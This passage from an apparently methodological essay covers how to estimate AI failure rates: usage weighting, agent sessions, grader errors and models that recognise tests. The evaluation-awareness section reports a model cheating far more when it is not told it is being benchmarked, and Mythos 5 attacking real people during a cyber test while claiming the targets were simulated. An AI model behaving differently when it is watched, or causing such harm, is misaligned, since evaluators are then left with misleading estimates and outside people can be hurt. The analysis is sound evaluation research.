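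overall success rate = Σᵢ Wᵢ Σⱼ Ωᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ

Here Wᵢ is the domain's share of use and Ωᵢⱼ is the subdomain's share within the domain.

An assessor can give the parameters of the prior as ranges, and HIP-LLM reports the resulting range of conclusions. As a simplified example, suppose the prior for a single failure rate is equivalent to one to three imaginary failures and one to three imaginary successes. After 3 failures in 10 tests, the estimated failure rate is between 29% and 43%. After 300 failures in 1,000 tests, it is between 30.0% and 30.2%.

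More tests do not reduce uncertainty about the weights in this way. HIP-LLM lets an assessor put a probability distribution on the weights, but its theorems and experiments use fixed weights, so the published ranges leave out uncertainty about how people will use the model.

That uncertainty can be large. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues varied the mix of two reading tests, BoolQ and RACE-H. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of BoolQ questions and 55.2% of RACE-H questions correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. These scores imply the following failure rates:

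| Share of RACE-H in use | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

The GPT-4o figures call for some caution because the paper elsewhere describes GPT-4o as more reliable than Claude Haiku 3.5 on RACE-H, although its own table gives Haiku a score of 85.9%.

The paper's simulations do not establish how much a wrong profile matters. With 19,000 tests, HIP-LLM was more accurate with deliberately mismatched weights than with the true ones. Two of the reported ranges for the median also lie entirely outside the corresponding 90% intervals, which could not happen if the calculations were right.

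A tester can herself account for uncertainty about the profile. If billing disputes could make up anywhere from 5% to 15% of use, the failure rate in the earlier example lies between about 2.5% and 5.4%, however many tests she runs. To narrow this range, she can count recent customer messages by task. Sorting 1,000 random messages gives the billing share a standard error of about 0.9 points, which contributes about 0.3 points to the standard error of the failure rate. She has to repeat the count as use changes.

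OpenAI's forecasts provide evidence about how much changes in use between releases matter. Williams and colleagues took conversations with GPT-5.2, regenerated the last reply with GPT-5.4, and used the results to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. They later repeated the procedure with GPT-5.4's own conversations. The difference between the two sets of results is the effect of the changed inputs. Any difference that remains between the second set and the actual rates comes mainly from the test environment, for example from tools that respond differently. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without the errors it caused, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

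Predictions from older inputs are less reliable. Sheahan and Carroll made similar predictions from public conversations that were two to three years old. The typical error was a factor of about three, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents than for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the public conversations had at most two user messages, so they provided little evidence about long tasks with tools.

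### Conversations and agent tasks

In a conversation, a customer's next message depends on the assistant's last answer. An agent's next input is often the result of its own last action, such as an error message from a command. The input distribution therefore depends on the system being tested, and prompts from an older assistant's logs come from situations that the older assistant's behavior led to.

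Suppose an agent works on tasks with 20 steps. It fails on 1% of steps before its first mistake and 30% after it, because the mistake stays in its context. A tester who runs each step from a correct recorded history will measure a failure rate of 1%. In use, the failure rate averages 3.6% over the 20 steps and is 6.0% on the last step.

Williams and colleagues regenerated only one reply per conversation, so their method does not capture how that reply would change the rest of the conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. But the main study covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations and excluded traffic from businesses, developers' own applications and OpenAI's coding agent. For agents, the tester also has to reproduce the files, websites and earlier tool results that the next step depends on.

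One solution is to treat a whole session as a single test. Engineers who assess nuclear plant protection systems similarly treat a continuous series of sensor readings as one demand on the system. The input x then describes the starting situation, including the task and the customer's goal, and f(x) is the average failure score of the sessions that start there. The Bayesian quadrature formulas apply again, but each test uses more of the budget, and the tester needs a simulated customer or environment that reacts realistically.

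Sessions must also be independent, which they are not if the assistant remembers earlier ones. To study this, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues asked 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous session, then recalculated their results with assumed BoolQ success rates of 94% and 94.5% instead of 91.5%. The estimates shifted smoothly. This is weak evidence that memory does little harm, because changing a success rate does not show what happens when one failure makes the next more likely.

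### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it treats a situation as a test. The measured scores can then be wrong for real use, even if every test input comes from real use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A system is monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch its bad behaviour, often by reading its written reasoning. That reasoning can also show that a model suspects it is being tested.

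Suppose, as an invented example, that in 96% of test runs a model considers that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure would not show that the model was convinced it was in a test, or that its behaviour changed. The model might have the same suspicion during real tasks, but the figure would not show how often.

To convert such a figure into an error in the failure rate, a tester needs two more quantities. Let a_test and a_use be the shares of cases in which the model considers that it might be in a test. Let s₁ be the failure rate when it does and s₀ the rate on the same tasks when it does not. If these two rates are the same in both settings, then

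S_use − S = (a_test − a_use) × (s₀ − s₁)

Suppose a_test is 96%, a_use is 5%, s₀ is 5% and s₁ is 1%. The failure rate is then 1.2% in the test and 4.8% in use. If s₀ and s₁ were equal, the 96% would have no effect on the estimate. Comparing the 96% of test runs with the other 4% would not reliably measure the difference between s₀ and s₁, because the two sets of tasks may differ in other ways. With 200 tests, the smaller set would also contain only eight runs.

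A better approach is to keep the task the same and change only the cue that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) added a line to the prompt telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used only one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. An explicit statement may also have a stronger effect than a model's own suspicion. Still, the result suggests that a test can understate a model's failure rate by a factor of about five if the model recognises it, and that a correction measured on one model may not apply to the next version.

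The error can also go in the other direction. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software that others rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

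Anthropic measures how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested influences what it does. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company's review of internal model states linked such suspicion to a concrete choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A tester needs that information to correct the estimated failure rate for this effect.

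Realistic inputs make models less likely to recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues used real conversations, GPT-5 models judged that they were being tested about as rarely as in actual use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. Search rules may make recognition more likely, because these rules favour unusual prompts, and prompts written to cause failures can look like tests.

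### Mistakes in grading

The recorded score is also wrong whenever the grader makes a mistake. Running more tests averages out random variation between runs, but it doesn't correct a grader's tendency to make particular mistakes.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and an automatic judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 2% of good answers. The table shows the average results for 10,000 answers.

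| | Flagged by the judge | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 |
| Good answers | 198 | 9,702 |

The judge flags 288 answers, so the measured failure rate is 2.9%. If the tester knew both of the judge's error rates exactly, she could calculate the true failure rate. But the result is sensitive to small mistakes in those rates. If she thought the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of good answers instead of 2%, she would calculate a failure rate of 0.4% instead of 1%.

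Having people check a random subset is safer. On average, the judge's failure rate in that subset will be 1.9 points higher than the rate from human labels. Subtracting this difference from the judge's rate over all the answers gives 1.0%. This is the difference estimator again, with the judge's labels in place of the surrogate's predictions.

The correction removes the bias but can be noisy. With 500 human checks, its standard error is about 0.6 points. Using only the 500 human labels would lower it to 0.4 points, because this judge makes more mistakes than there are real failures. The tester can do better by using the judge to divide the answers into flagged and unflagged groups. If people check a random 150 flagged answers and a random 350 unflagged ones, and she weights the results by group size, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points. However, there is about a 70% chance that the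 350 include none of the failures the judge missed. In that case, both her estimate and its standard error will usually be too low.

Grading mistakes also affect the choice of tests. If the judge tends to flag harmless answers about medicine, the surrogate learns to predict failures there, and a search rule will use tests on those answers. HIP-LLM assumes a perfect grader and leaves this problem to future work. Human checks do not fully solve it, because people can disagree about what counts as a failure, especially in open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

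Williams and colleagues used the same automatic graders before and after release, which makes the two failure rates easier to compare but can hide the graders' mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of good answers both times, the forecast can match the later measurement while both are far above the true rate. To detect this, people would have to check random answers from both periods.
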